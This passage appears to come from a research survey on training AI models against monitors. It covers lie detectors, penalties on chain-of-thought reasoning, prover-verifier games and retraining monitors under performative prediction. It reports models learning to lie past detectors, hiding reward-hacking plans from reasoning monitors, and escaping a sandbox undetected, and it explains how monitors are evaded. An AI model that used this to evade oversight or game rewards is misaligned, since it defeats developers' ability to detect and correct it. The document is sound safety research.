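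Misconduct by a deployed model may be rarer than this, so a developer who trains a monitor for average accuracy on realistic data could end up with one that hardly checks. Kirchner and colleagues' equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions avoids this problem. Hammond and Adam-Day go further by having the verifier in their game minimise the sum of its error rates on the worst good case and the worst bad case. They prove that approximate equilibria of this game correspond to valid protocols, meaning those in which the two rates add up to less than 1. However, no test on a sample can establish the worst case, and their experiments did not optimise it directly.

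### Incomplete searches and missing answer keys

The theorem also assumes a prover that finds every fault in the verifier's rule. Real training stops at some point, and a verifier that looks sound then may still have faults that no prover has found. Training may also never approach the equilibrium. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models with 1 billion parameters on a related game, in which a prover breaks a claim into parts and an estimator judges how likely each part is to be true. In theory, that game favours honest provers, but the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

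The method also requires a ground-truth check for every training problem, because training the verifier and rewarding the prover both depend on knowing which solutions are correct. Developers most need a trained verifier for tasks that lack such a check. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a verifier trained on problems with known answers will also work on those tasks, but they trained on only one kind of problem and did not test this.

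Developers can get some labels by adding errors to work they know is good. In *SPC* (2025), a "sneaky generator" inserts an error into one step of a solution and wins if a critic fails to notice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a step-by-step judge in much the same way. These methods give the verifier many examples of nearly correct work, though planted errors may differ from those a model would make or choose on its own.

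### Facing a stronger model

A verifier at the true equilibrium would withstand any prover, including one far more capable than those in its training, but a trained verifier has only withstood particular attacks. Kirchner and colleagues therefore define soundness relative to provers from the same family of models. Their count of attack steps measures how much work a known kind of attacker needed to find a fault, and a stronger model may find one sooner.

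Some evidence suggests that a weaker verifier can resist a stronger model even without special training. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued for wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions over up to 12 rounds with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of cases. This rose to 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. However, Sonnet was only prompted to deceive, not trained against Haiku, and according to the paper, these rates do not cover every strategy a prover might use.

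Whether a verifier stays reliable against a stronger model probably depends on what it has learned to check. Even a skilled prover can't point to a blue plus that isn't there, so a verifier that examines the location is safe. But a stronger model can more easily imitate a tidy style or a confident tone, so a verifier that relies on these is at risk. A developer who keeps the same verifier while the models grow also widens the size gap between them, and the smallest verifier in the OpenAI experiment was already too weak for training to work.

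Some claims may have no proof that a weak verifier can check. Pointing to a backdoor in a program takes one line, but showing that a long program has none may require an argument about all of it. If the model has to prove that its code is harmless, a sound verifier may reject most honest work. The developer could instead ask the model to prove a narrower, easier claim, such as that the program never opens a network connection.

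## Rewarding a model for passing its monitor

Prover-verifier games rely on an answer key during training. A developer who has only an imperfect monitor can include its verdicts in the reward, which penalizes the model whenever the monitor flags it, or use them only to observe the model. A model that loses reward for flags may learn to behave better or to misbehave in ways the monitor misses, and the number of flags falls in both cases.

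### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether training a model with a lie detector makes it honest or teaches it to evade the detector. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question and two answers, one true and one that contradicts the background. In one example, an app's log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children. When the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the false answer is that nothing has.

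The experiment imitates a developer with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers cannot recognise the lies and prefer them to the truth. Expensive labellers recognise and reject them, but the developer can't afford to have them read every answer, so a lie detector selects the ones they should review. The detector is a simple classifier trained on 5% of the examples. It reads the internal activity of the original model, usually Llama-3.1-8B, as that model processes an answer.

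A lie that the detector missed was worth +2, a true answer +1, and a lie it caught −1. These values determined how often the simulated labellers preferred one answer to another, and they preferred a missed lie to a true answer about 73% of the time. A reward model learned from these preferences, then scored the answers of the model being trained. The detector was used only for labelling.

The researchers compared on-policy training, in which the model writes new answers and learns from their scores, with off-policy training, in which it learns from a fixed set of answers that it did not write. GPT-4o then counted the lies in the trained models' answers to new questions, and its judgments matched human judgments 91% of the time.

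With on-policy training, over 85% of the answers were lies once the detection rate was below about 75%. The exact tipping point varied between about 60% and 75%, depending partly on the reward model. With off-policy training, lies stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates and increased gradually as the detector got worse. Three of the trained models show the range:

| Training | Detection rate | Answers that were lies |
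|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama model lied in 22% of its answers, mostly when it was following an instruction in the background or when the lie was trivial. A rate just under 25% is therefore no improvement on the original model, while 8% is a clear improvement.

### When lying should stop paying

Suppose the detector had the same probability p of catching every lie. The average reward for lying would then be

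p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 3p.

Cundy and Gleave give this average reward for a lie. It equals 1, the reward for the truth, when the detection rate p is 1/3. (This break-even point is calculated here and is not a result from their paper.) If misses fell at random, any detector that caught more than a third of lies would make honesty the better choice. At a detection rate of 70%, a lie would earn −0.1 on average.

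The on-policy models kept lying at detection rates around twice the break-even point, which is consistent with their learning to tell lies that the detector misses. The formula still holds if p is the detection rate on the lies the model actually tells. A model facing a detector that catches 70% of lies overall therefore only has to shift towards lies that the detector catches less than a third of the time for lying to remain worthwhile. The trained models went much further than this. The detector used in their training caught hardly any of their lies, so those lies earned an average reward of nearly 2.

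### What kept some models honest

A lie that the detector misses gets more reward than the truth at any detection rate, so a perfect optimiser would lie unless the detector caught every lie. The models trained with good detectors stayed mostly honest because they did not find the lies that their detectors would have missed.

One obstacle was that the reward model had too few missed lies to learn from. The data contained about 60,000 lies, so a detector that caught 70% of them missed 18,000, and one that caught 95% missed 3,000. With fewer examples, the reward model was worse at recognising which lies get through. In one version of the experiment, it recognised about 55% of the missed lies when the detector caught 70% of all lies, and about 35% when the detector caught 88%. A reward model that can't tell missed lies from caught ones can only give every lie roughly the average score, which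 is −0.64 at a detection rate of 88%.

But the share of lies fell from about 90% to about 25% between those two detection rates, which Cundy and Gleave consider too large a change to attribute to the reward model alone. The reward model's limits still mattered. When they trained it on the true reward values, as a stand-in for a more capable reward model, the detection rate needed for honesty rose from about 60% to about 75%. A developer who uses a monitor's verdict directly as the reward, as in the experiments with frozen judges, probably loses all the protection those limits provided.

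Another obstacle was the penalty on drift from the starting model. On-policy training maximised

reward − β × D,

where D measures how far the model's answers have drifted and β sets the size of the penalty. If a model comes to give only one kind of answer, which the starting model gave with probability q, D is about ln(1/q). A missed lie earns 1 more than the truth. As a rough calculation, then, a β of 0.1 makes a kind of lie unprofitable if the starting model told it less than once in 22,000 answers. A β of 0.05 does so only if it was rarer than one in 480 million.

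In the experiments, at a detection rate of about 70%, a large enough β brought lying close to zero, while with β below 0.05 about 90% of the answers were lies that the detector missed. Very small values also made the answers repetitive and formulaic. At a detection rate of about 90%, β mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models can rely on this penalty, because reasoning models are being trained with smaller and smaller values of β.

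Off-policy training helped by limiting exploration. An on-policy model wrote eight answers to each question and received a score for each, so it could learn which lies scored well. An off-policy model had only one pair of answers per question and little chance to work out what made a particular lie succeed. Its rate of lying stayed fairly close to the rate at which the labellers preferred lies, so it seems to have learned how often lies were preferred rather than which ones would pass. But on-policy training generally produces better models, so few developers will want to give it up.

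### False alarms and the price of a good detector

The detector could be set to catch almost any share of lies, but catching more lies meant more false alarms. When the researchers aimed for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught about 68% of lies, and at 1% it caught about 91%. Catching more than 99% meant flagging over 10% of true answers. Each false alarm leads to an expensive review, so a developer who wants to save money has a reason to choose a low false alarm rate, the kind of setting that produced lying models.

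Another way to save money is to skip the reviews and penalise whatever the detector flags. With 60,000 pairs of answers, a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%, this would avoid 48,600 reviews. In a preliminary test, the models were still mostly honest at detection rates of 80–90%. Above 90%, lying increased again, most clearly in a single run at 95%. Cundy and Gleave suggest that false alarms caused the increase. When true answers also lose reward for being flagged, the data contain more information about what the detector reacts to. In the extreme case, where the detector catches every lie but flags many true answers, the best strategy is to tell the truth in a form that it doesn't flag.

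These thresholds come from one dataset, in which every lie contradicts text the model has just read and the detector was trained on examples of the same kind. Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size. Larger models could move the tipping point in either direction, because lie detectors work slightly better on them, but the models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

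### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read this text for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to pass a programming test without solving the problem. Developers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking. Because the reasoning often reveals reward hacking, developers might penalise a model whenever it writes about a plan to do it.

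Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, and the developer subtracts 1 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and writes about it | 0 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut without writing about it | 1 |

With the penalty, honest work earns more reward than open cheating, but silent cheating earns more than either. The model loses nothing by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning, as long as it can take the shortcut without writing the plan down. As the term was used for the Kenyan phone data, innocent-looking reasoning is easy to fake.

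In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor found plans for reward hacking in its reasoning. The model's reasoning stopped triggering the monitor, but the model continued to hack its reward.

Google later produced the same effect by accident, when a penalty for shortcuts also reached a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that this happened in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the run, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

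If shortcuts became more common at the same rate as those features, for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 at the end, about 46 silent. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while disclosed ones fell by only about a tenth. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have seen talk of hacking drop by 61% and might have concluded that the problem was mostly solved.

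Nobody designed this run as an experiment, but it can be compared with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. The model in that run mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the model in this run to stop mentioning it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

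OpenAI has the same policy and has made the same mistake. CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* reproduces an announcement from May 2026 in which OpenAI disclosed that it had graded a limited amount of written reasoning while training models it later released. OpenAI found no clear evidence that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. The two companies' findings don't necessarily conflict, because a small amount of grading may have little effect, or OpenAI's tests may have missed a small change.

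Training can put pressure on a model's reasoning even without penalising it directly. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other causes, including a badly specified reward and the fact that one model writes both the reasoning and the answer. Because training adjusts the same weights for both, a model that a monitor penalises for admitting something in its answers may also stop admitting it in its reasoning, even though the monitor never reads the reasoning.

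### How readable reasoning is now

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Until early 2026, findings on models' written reasoning were fairly encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) described monitoring this reasoning as effective for detecting misbehaviour, though possibly fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor and that models had trouble controlling what they wrote in it.

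Gemini 3.1 Pro was already an exception. Cheng points out that it scored higher than any current model on a later test of such control. Nobody had noticed when Google released it, because the test did not yet exist.

The evidence from late 2026 is worse. A passage from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. That essay predicts that monitoring of written reasoning will very probably be unable to do its present job within a year. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's own tests of new models and concludes that many properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

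One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best earlier model tested could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use.

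Given these results, penalties on reasoning may do more harm to newer models than they did to the model that Baker and colleagues trained. A model can avoid the penalty by leaving its plan to cheat out of its reasoning only if it can cheat without writing the plan down.

Models' reasoning may well become less readable even if no developer ever penalises it. If models keep getting better at solving hard problems without written steps, they will have less need to write down the plans that a monitor looks for.

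A developer whose monitor is catching less needs to know whether the reasoning has become less informative or the monitor is misreading it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes treating monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each with its own indicator, the last being that the monitor catches the harm. If several indicators show a problem, the earliest one in the chain is the place to look first.

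### Never, or only under stated conditions

Some researchers think developers should never train a model against a monitor. This rule is best read as covering only the monitors that a developer relies on to discover misconduct, since a literal reading would rule out all training with judges. Others would allow training against a monitor under certain conditions. Cundy and Gleave consider it safest when the detector catches over 90% of relevant cases, training is off-policy, a strong penalty keeps the model close to an honest starting model, and the developer checks for evasion with another monitor that isn't used in training.

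The first argument for never rewarding a model for passing its monitor is that doing so gives the model an incentive to evade it. Cundy and Gleave themselves say that it generally seems unwise to optimise against a monitoring measure, and that the best strategy in their setup is still to lie without being caught. Such training can also make the monitor uninformative. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of bad outputs, raises no false alarms and flags 0.9% of all outputs. If the model wasn't trained against the monitor, about 1% of its outputs are bad. If the model has learned to evade the monitor, most of its outputs could be bad and the monitor could still flag only 0.9%.

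Supporters of conditional use can reply that training can favour lying even when the monitor is left out. Without the detector, Cundy and Gleave's cheap labellers would have preferred the lie 73% of the time. Training with a detector that caught 95% of lies reduced lies to 8% of answers. Cundy and Gleave also cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced a model's flattery by using a flattery detector to choose among its answers.

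However, a developer may not be able to tell whether the conditions hold. The detection rate has to be high on the outputs the model will produce after training, and nobody can sample those beforehand. Because the change in behaviour was so abrupt, a developer who believes that a detector catches 80% of lies, when it catches 65%, could end up with a model that lies nearly all the time. The conditions on off-policy training and a strong drift penalty also conflict with how developers now train their most capable models.

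Even when a model learns to lie without failing the detector, some of its lies may still be detectable. In one of the lying on-policy models, almost all the answers scored just low enough to pass, but many still scored much higher than honest answers do. A stricter threshold would have caught many of them but raised more false alarms. This gap between lying and honest answers probably remained because the labels depended only on whether an answer passed, so the model gained nothing from lowering its score further. If the reward had depended on the score itself, the gap might have disappeared.

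The strength of each position depends on what the monitor checks. Zhou's solve-first judge let no wrong answers through even when it supplied the reward, so there is little reason to keep such a judge out of training. The case for keeping a monitor out of training is strongest when it reads written reasoning, because a model can change what it writes without changing what it does. A developer can instead penalise shortcuts when another check finds them, without rewarding or penalising the reasoning. Lie detectors fall somewhere in between, and the evidence for using them in training comes from one dataset.

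Models' reasoning is becoming less readable, but it is still informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats monitors that read an agent's actions and reasoning as a core way to stop it before it does harm. Penalising the reasoning would weaken that protection sooner and, on the evidence from Google's run, would not improve behaviour. A developer would lose less by doing so if the reasoning will soon be uninformative anyway.

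### Why one monitor should stay out of training

A developer who trains a model against a monitor needs a second monitor whose verdicts never influence the model. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are bad at first, and monitors A and B each catch 90% of them without false alarms, so each flags 18% of all outputs. The developer then trains the model against A until A flags only 1%.

| What the model learned | Bad outputs | A flags | B flags |
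|---|---|---|---|
| To behave better | About 1% | 1% | About 1% |
| To evade A only | 20% | 1% | 18% |
| To evade both | 20% | 1% | 1% |

Monitor A gives the same reading in all three cases. Monitor B exposes the second case but not the third, which looks the same as success on both monitors. The third case is a real risk when both monitors respond to how plausible an answer looks, as Zhou's judges did, so the monitor kept out of training should rely on a different kind of evidence from the monitor used in the reward. When both monitors' readings improve, only a ground-truth check can show whether the outputs have improved too.

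Google's accidental run shows how useful it can be to have a measure based on the solutions themselves. The penalty affected what the model wrote about shortcuts, but this measure rose as the model wrote less about hacking, which exposed the problem.

Keeping a monitor out of training takes more than keeping it out of the reward. If a developer deletes the training examples that B flags, or asks labellers to check them again, B's verdicts still shape the model. Cundy and Gleave's detector influenced only the labels, yet the on-policy models still learned to evade it. When B flags an output, the developer should find the cause, such as a task that rewards a shortcut, fix it, and retrain from a version of the model that predates the problem. Penalising the flagged outputs would make B another training monitor.

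Using B to choose among finished models also selects for models that evade it, but only weakly. If one training run in 100 produces a model that evades B, a developer who picks the best-looking of eight runs will choose such a model at most 8% of the time. Reinforcement learning makes thousands of such choices, each building on the last. A developer can therefore use B occasionally without making it worthless, but the risk of choosing a model that evades it grows with the number of versions they try.

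Written reasoning can serve as monitor B as long as training doesn't penalise it, which is a practical reason for the policy at Google and OpenAI. The reasoning can reveal a plan that an output monitor misses. Because the reasoning is becoming less readable, developers will also need to keep other monitors in reserve.

A model can work out how to get past a monitor that had no influence on its training. In another of AISI's tests, models tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. It refused to try in 64% of the episodes, so undetected escapes made up about 16%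 of all episodes. The monitor belonged to an outside tester, so the model had presumably never trained against it. But the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

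## Retraining the monitor as the model changes

A monitor that works today can fail after the model changes, even if the monitor's verdicts never influenced the model's training. The usual remedy is to collect the model's recent outputs, label them with a ground-truth check and retrain the monitor on them. The model may then respond to the new monitor, which would require another round of retraining. This cycle may settle on a monitor that needs no further change, or it may never end. Theorists have worked out when each happens, mostly for predictors used on people.

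### Stable and optimal rules

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that considers an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write θ for a predictor's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once its owner puts it to use. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the predictor does on a case z. The predictor's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

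PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

A predictor is performatively optimal if no other predictor has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other predictor on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same predictor.

The two spam filters described earlier show how a stable filter can differ from an optimal one. Filter A is optimal because it makes fewer errors than filter B once senders have adapted. But an owner who runs A and retrains on the mail it receives will switch to B, which looks better on that mail. B still looks better than A after senders adapt to it, so further retraining keeps returning B. B is therefore stable, even though retraining has left the owner worse off.

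A survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), also called *Performative Prediction*, compares stable points to echo chambers, because the owner sees nothing that contradicts the current predictor even if a better one exists. An owner can check for stability by training a new predictor on current data and seeing whether it beats the one in use. Optimality is harder to check, because the owner can't tell from current data how another predictor would perform once people had responded to it.

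For an AI monitor, D(θ) would be the outputs that the model produces after adapting to the monitor. This is partly an analogy, because Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same predictor always produces the same data. A language model that has learned a trick may keep using it when the developer brings back an old monitor.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable predictor if

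ε < γ/β.

- **Sensitivity (ε)** is how strongly the data respond to the predictor. If the settings change by a distance r, the data shift by at most εr. The shift is the smallest average distance that cases must move to turn one dataset into the other.
- **Strong convexity (γ)** is how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best settings. A larger γ fixes the best settings more firmly.
- **Smoothness (β)** limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the settings or the cases change. A smaller β means a smoother loss.

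If two predictors' settings are a distance r apart, their data differ by at most εr, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεr. Because the slope changes at a rate of at least γ as the settings move, the best settings for the two datasets are at most βεr/γ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two predictors by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 1/2, ten rounds bring the predictor about a thousand times closer to the stable one.

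In the threshold example, an output is good if its true score is at least 0.6, but the model inflates the scores the monitor measures. Suppose the developer sets the threshold in each round to the average measured score of outputs whose true score is exactly 0.6. That choice minimises the squared loss (z − θ)², for which γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if ε is below 1.

If the model inflates scores by a fifth of the current threshold, the next threshold is 0.6 + 0.2θ. A threshold that starts at 0.6 rises to 0.72, 0.744 and 0.749, and settles at 0.75. If the model inflated scores by the whole threshold (ε = 1), each round would raise the threshold by 0.6 until it passed the top of the scale.

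Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal predictors are close together when the data respond weakly to the predictor. They show that each of their conditions is needed by giving an example of failure without it.

Language-model monitors probably don't meet these conditions. The loss of a large neural network is not convex, and small changes in a monitor can have large effects on a model. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a dozen changed verdicts made a model stop answering most questions of one kind. Cundy and Gleave's models went from mostly honest to mostly lying over a narrow range of detection rates. The theorem suggests that gradual changes to a monitor are safer than abrupt ones, but it doesn't guarantee that retraining a judge will converge.

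### The stable signal

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies what happens when the data respond strongly to the predictor. He assumes that the average outcome has two parts: af*, which does not depend on the predictor, and bf, which is a reaction to the predictor f currently in use. He calls f* the stable signal. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video. The stable signal is the video's quality, and the reaction is the extra viewing from displaying the video prominently.

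If the owner minimises squared loss plus a penalty of d times the squared prediction, each round of retraining gives

f(t+1) = (a f* + b f(t)) / (1 + d).

By analogy, f could be a monitor's prediction of how much more often than average each kind of output is bad. The stable signal might then reflect how strongly each kind of task encourages cheating. A negative b means the model misbehaves less where the monitor predicts more misbehaviour.

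Suppose a is 1, b is −2, and the monitor starts by predicting no differences. The table gives its later predictions as multiples of f*.

| Round | No penalty (d = 0) | Penalty (d = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 4 | −5 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.23 |

Without the penalty, the model's reaction is twice as large as the prediction that caused it, so each correction overshoots by more than the last. The penalty makes the predictions settle at 0.2. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the settling point by b/(1 + d), which is −2 without the penalty and −2/3 with it. Retraining therefore converges when the absolute value of b is less than 1 + d.

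Developers normally use such penalties, known as regularisation, to stop a predictor from fitting noise. Here the penalty stops the predictor from overreacting to the latest data. It also changes the stable prediction, which would be 1/3 without the penalty. Hardt concludes that retraining finds the direction of the stable signal but not its size. A monitor with this property could rank kinds of output by risk, but its scores would not show how many bad outputs to expect.

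The developer can calculate the size of the reaction if it stays constant. In the column without a penalty, the prediction first changed by +1 and then by −2. The ratio of these changes, −2, is b, so after two rounds the developer can calculate the stable prediction, 1/(1 − b), which is 1/3. Hardt shows that this method fails if the reaction changes over time, as it probably would for a model still in training.

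Even the ranking can change if the model reacts more strongly to being watched on some tasks than on others. Suppose d is 2. A kind of output with a signal of 1 and a b of −2 settles at 0.2, while a kind with a signal of 0.75 and no reaction (a b of 0) settles at 0.25, so the monitor ranks the second kind as riskier. That ranking is right while the monitor is in use, but a developer who stopped monitoring the first kind because of it would see the misbehaviour return.

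Hardt allows the mix of cases to change freely but requires every kind of case to keep appearing, so the result does not cover a monitored model that invents a new kind of output. The result also assumes that a stable rule exists, which may not be true. If b is 1 and there is no penalty, the prediction grows by the same amount in every round and never settles.

### Chasing a behaviour that moves

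Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining never converges. A predictor chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if that number is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is lower. With retraining, the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

A monitor can keep missing a model's bad behaviour even if the developer retrains it after each round. Suppose the model can put its bad behaviour in place A or place B, and the developer can watch only one. After each round, the developer learns where the behaviour was and sets the monitor to watch that place. The model then learns which place the monitor is watching and uses the other.

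| Round | Monitor watches | Bad behaviour is in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | A | B |
| 4 | B | A |

The monitor is always one step late and catches nothing, even though the developer retrains it on correct labels every time. Neither place is a stable choice. Counting all past sightings doesn't help if the monitor still watches a single place that the model can predict.

If the developer instead tosses a coin to pick the monitor's rule after the model has chosen a place for the behaviour, the monitor catches the behaviour half the time. The earlier discussion of choosing a monitor at random used the same method, but here the purpose is to stop the model and the monitor from repeatedly adapting to each other.

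Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a general version of this result using regret, which is the total loss from the rules an owner used minus the total loss from the best single rule in hindsight. Over 100 rounds of the chase, the monitor catches nothing, while one that always watched A would have caught the behaviour 50 times on the same record, so the regret is 50 misses.

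Farina and Perdomo prove that if an owner uses a method whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero, choosing at random among the rules it produced is approximately stable. The main idea of the proof is that low regret means no fixed rule would have done much better on the data that arose. Because those data came from the owner's own rules, this is almost the definition of stability. The rest of the proof shows that chance differences between the sample and the underlying data average out.

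In the example, the owner could adjust the probability of watching A in small steps instead of switching completely. With online gradient descent, a standard method, the regret after T rounds would be at most 1.5√T misses, which is 45 misses after 900 rounds. The best fixed choice would have caught the behaviour at least 450 times in those rounds, so the monitor would catch it at least 405 times on average.

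This result needs no assumption about how strongly or smoothly the data respond to the rule. Farina and Perdomo also extend it to data that depend on every rule the owner has used, which is closer to the case of a model that retains ways of evading earlier monitors. By contrast, a single stable rule may not exist, and even if one does, it can be too hard to compute.

### Update speed and who leads

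In a cycle of retraining, the model adapts to each new monitor before the developer retrains again. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that when two sides update at different speeds, the slower side becomes the leader in a Stackelberg game, because the faster side has time to respond to each move the slower side makes.

If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can tailor their messages to it, so the filter's owner leads and the spammers respond. If the owner retrains the filter every few hours and the spammers revise their messages once a week, fooling the current filter helps them little. The spammers then lead, because they do better to choose messages that will still get through after the owner retrains the filter on them.

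The owner can benefit from following. Zrnic and colleagues analyse an owner who predicts an outcome from a feature that agents can inflate. If the true weight on this feature is 1, its natural variance is 1, and agents can inflate it by up to 2, the paper's formulas give these results.

| Leader | Inflation | Owner's weight on the feature | Owner's extra loss | Agents' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
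| Owner | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Agents | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the owner leads, agents take the weight as given and inflate the feature as much as they can. When the agents lead, they know that inflating the feature by m will make the owner reduce the weight to 1/(1 + m²). Their gain is m/(1 + m²), which is highest when m is 1, so they stop there. Both sides do better than when the owner leads.

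Reacting quickly can also give the other party something to exploit. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who logged off together to push prices up, then logged back on to earn the higher fares. A capable model might similarly produce outputs meant to influence how its developer retrains the monitor, although none of the experiments here tested this.

The theory assumes that one side updates much faster than the other and that agents learn from the long-run results of their choices. A frozen judge is the slowest possible monitor, so a developer who uses one is the leader. Retraining the judge after every training step would make the developer more like a follower, but the benefit in the table depends on agents anticipating the owner's reaction. An ordinary training algorithm reinforces whatever the current judge rewards, without accounting for how the developer will change the judge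 next. A deployed model that reasons about its monitor might show more restraint.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report in their survey that updating a rule after every new case works well when the data change little in response to the rule, but when the data change a lot, collecting more data before each update leads to a stable rule faster.

### Four rounds of retraining a reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining on language models. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a reward model learns people's preferences and then supplies the training reward. The reward model serves as the monitor, so this evidence is directly relevant to judges used in training.

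The trained model had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, took the place of human labellers and served as the ground-truth check. Each round had three steps:

1. The current model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the labeller chose the better one.
2. A new reward model learned from these choices.
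3. The researchers trained the model against the new reward model for 6,000 steps.

They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the model over-optimised. Its score from the reward model stayed high while its score from the labeller fell sharply, dropping below zero once the model had drifted far from its starting point. By the fourth round, models that restarted from the original version kept a positive labeller score even after drifting that far. The gap between the two scores narrowed from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained in every version. Within each round, the gap grew again as the model moved beyond the kinds of answers the reward model had learned from.

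Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest labels. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one, although combinations improved considerably with reward models of 160 million parameters.

Restarting from the original model in every round gave the most reliable results. When the researchers continued from the previous round's model instead, it failed to recover from early exploitation of the reward model. It over-optimised again in the second round, and its average labeller score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Models that restarted each round kept improving under a similar scheme for reusing labels, so a better reward model was not enough to repair the damage from early exploitation.

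Wolf and colleagues say this happens because the model's answers become less varied during long training, which leaves later rounds with little to improve on. Blending the previous model with its starting point helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. A developer who discovers that a model has exploited its monitor should therefore go back to an earlier version of the model as well as retrain the monitor.

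The models were small, and the labeller could judge every pair of answers. Developers rarely have a ground-truth check they can use so freely.

### Updating the monitor during a training run

A developer can also update the monitor while the model is still training. *Cooper* (2025) compares a fixed reward model with one updated alongside the trained model. With the fixed reward model, accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while the training reward jumped nearly to its maximum. With the updated one, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58%.

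*ActProbe* (2026) describes an even faster schedule for a detector that predicts when a robot is about to fail. The researchers retrained the detector from scratch after every update to the robot's controller, using recent attempts plus a fixed set of 200 attempts from the original controller. Without the fixed set, the detector would have had too few failures to learn from once the robot improved. This schedule was practical because the detector had only about 24,000 parameters and each attempt clearly succeeded or failed, which provided its label. A developer retraining a language-model monitor could also keep a permanent set of old failures, but would have to get labels some other way.

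Not every monitor needs such frequent updates. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), researchers built monitors from the original model's internal activity, froze them and used them in the reward for a coding task. In runs of up to 720 training steps, the monitors almost completely suppressed reward hacking while the share of honest solutions rose.

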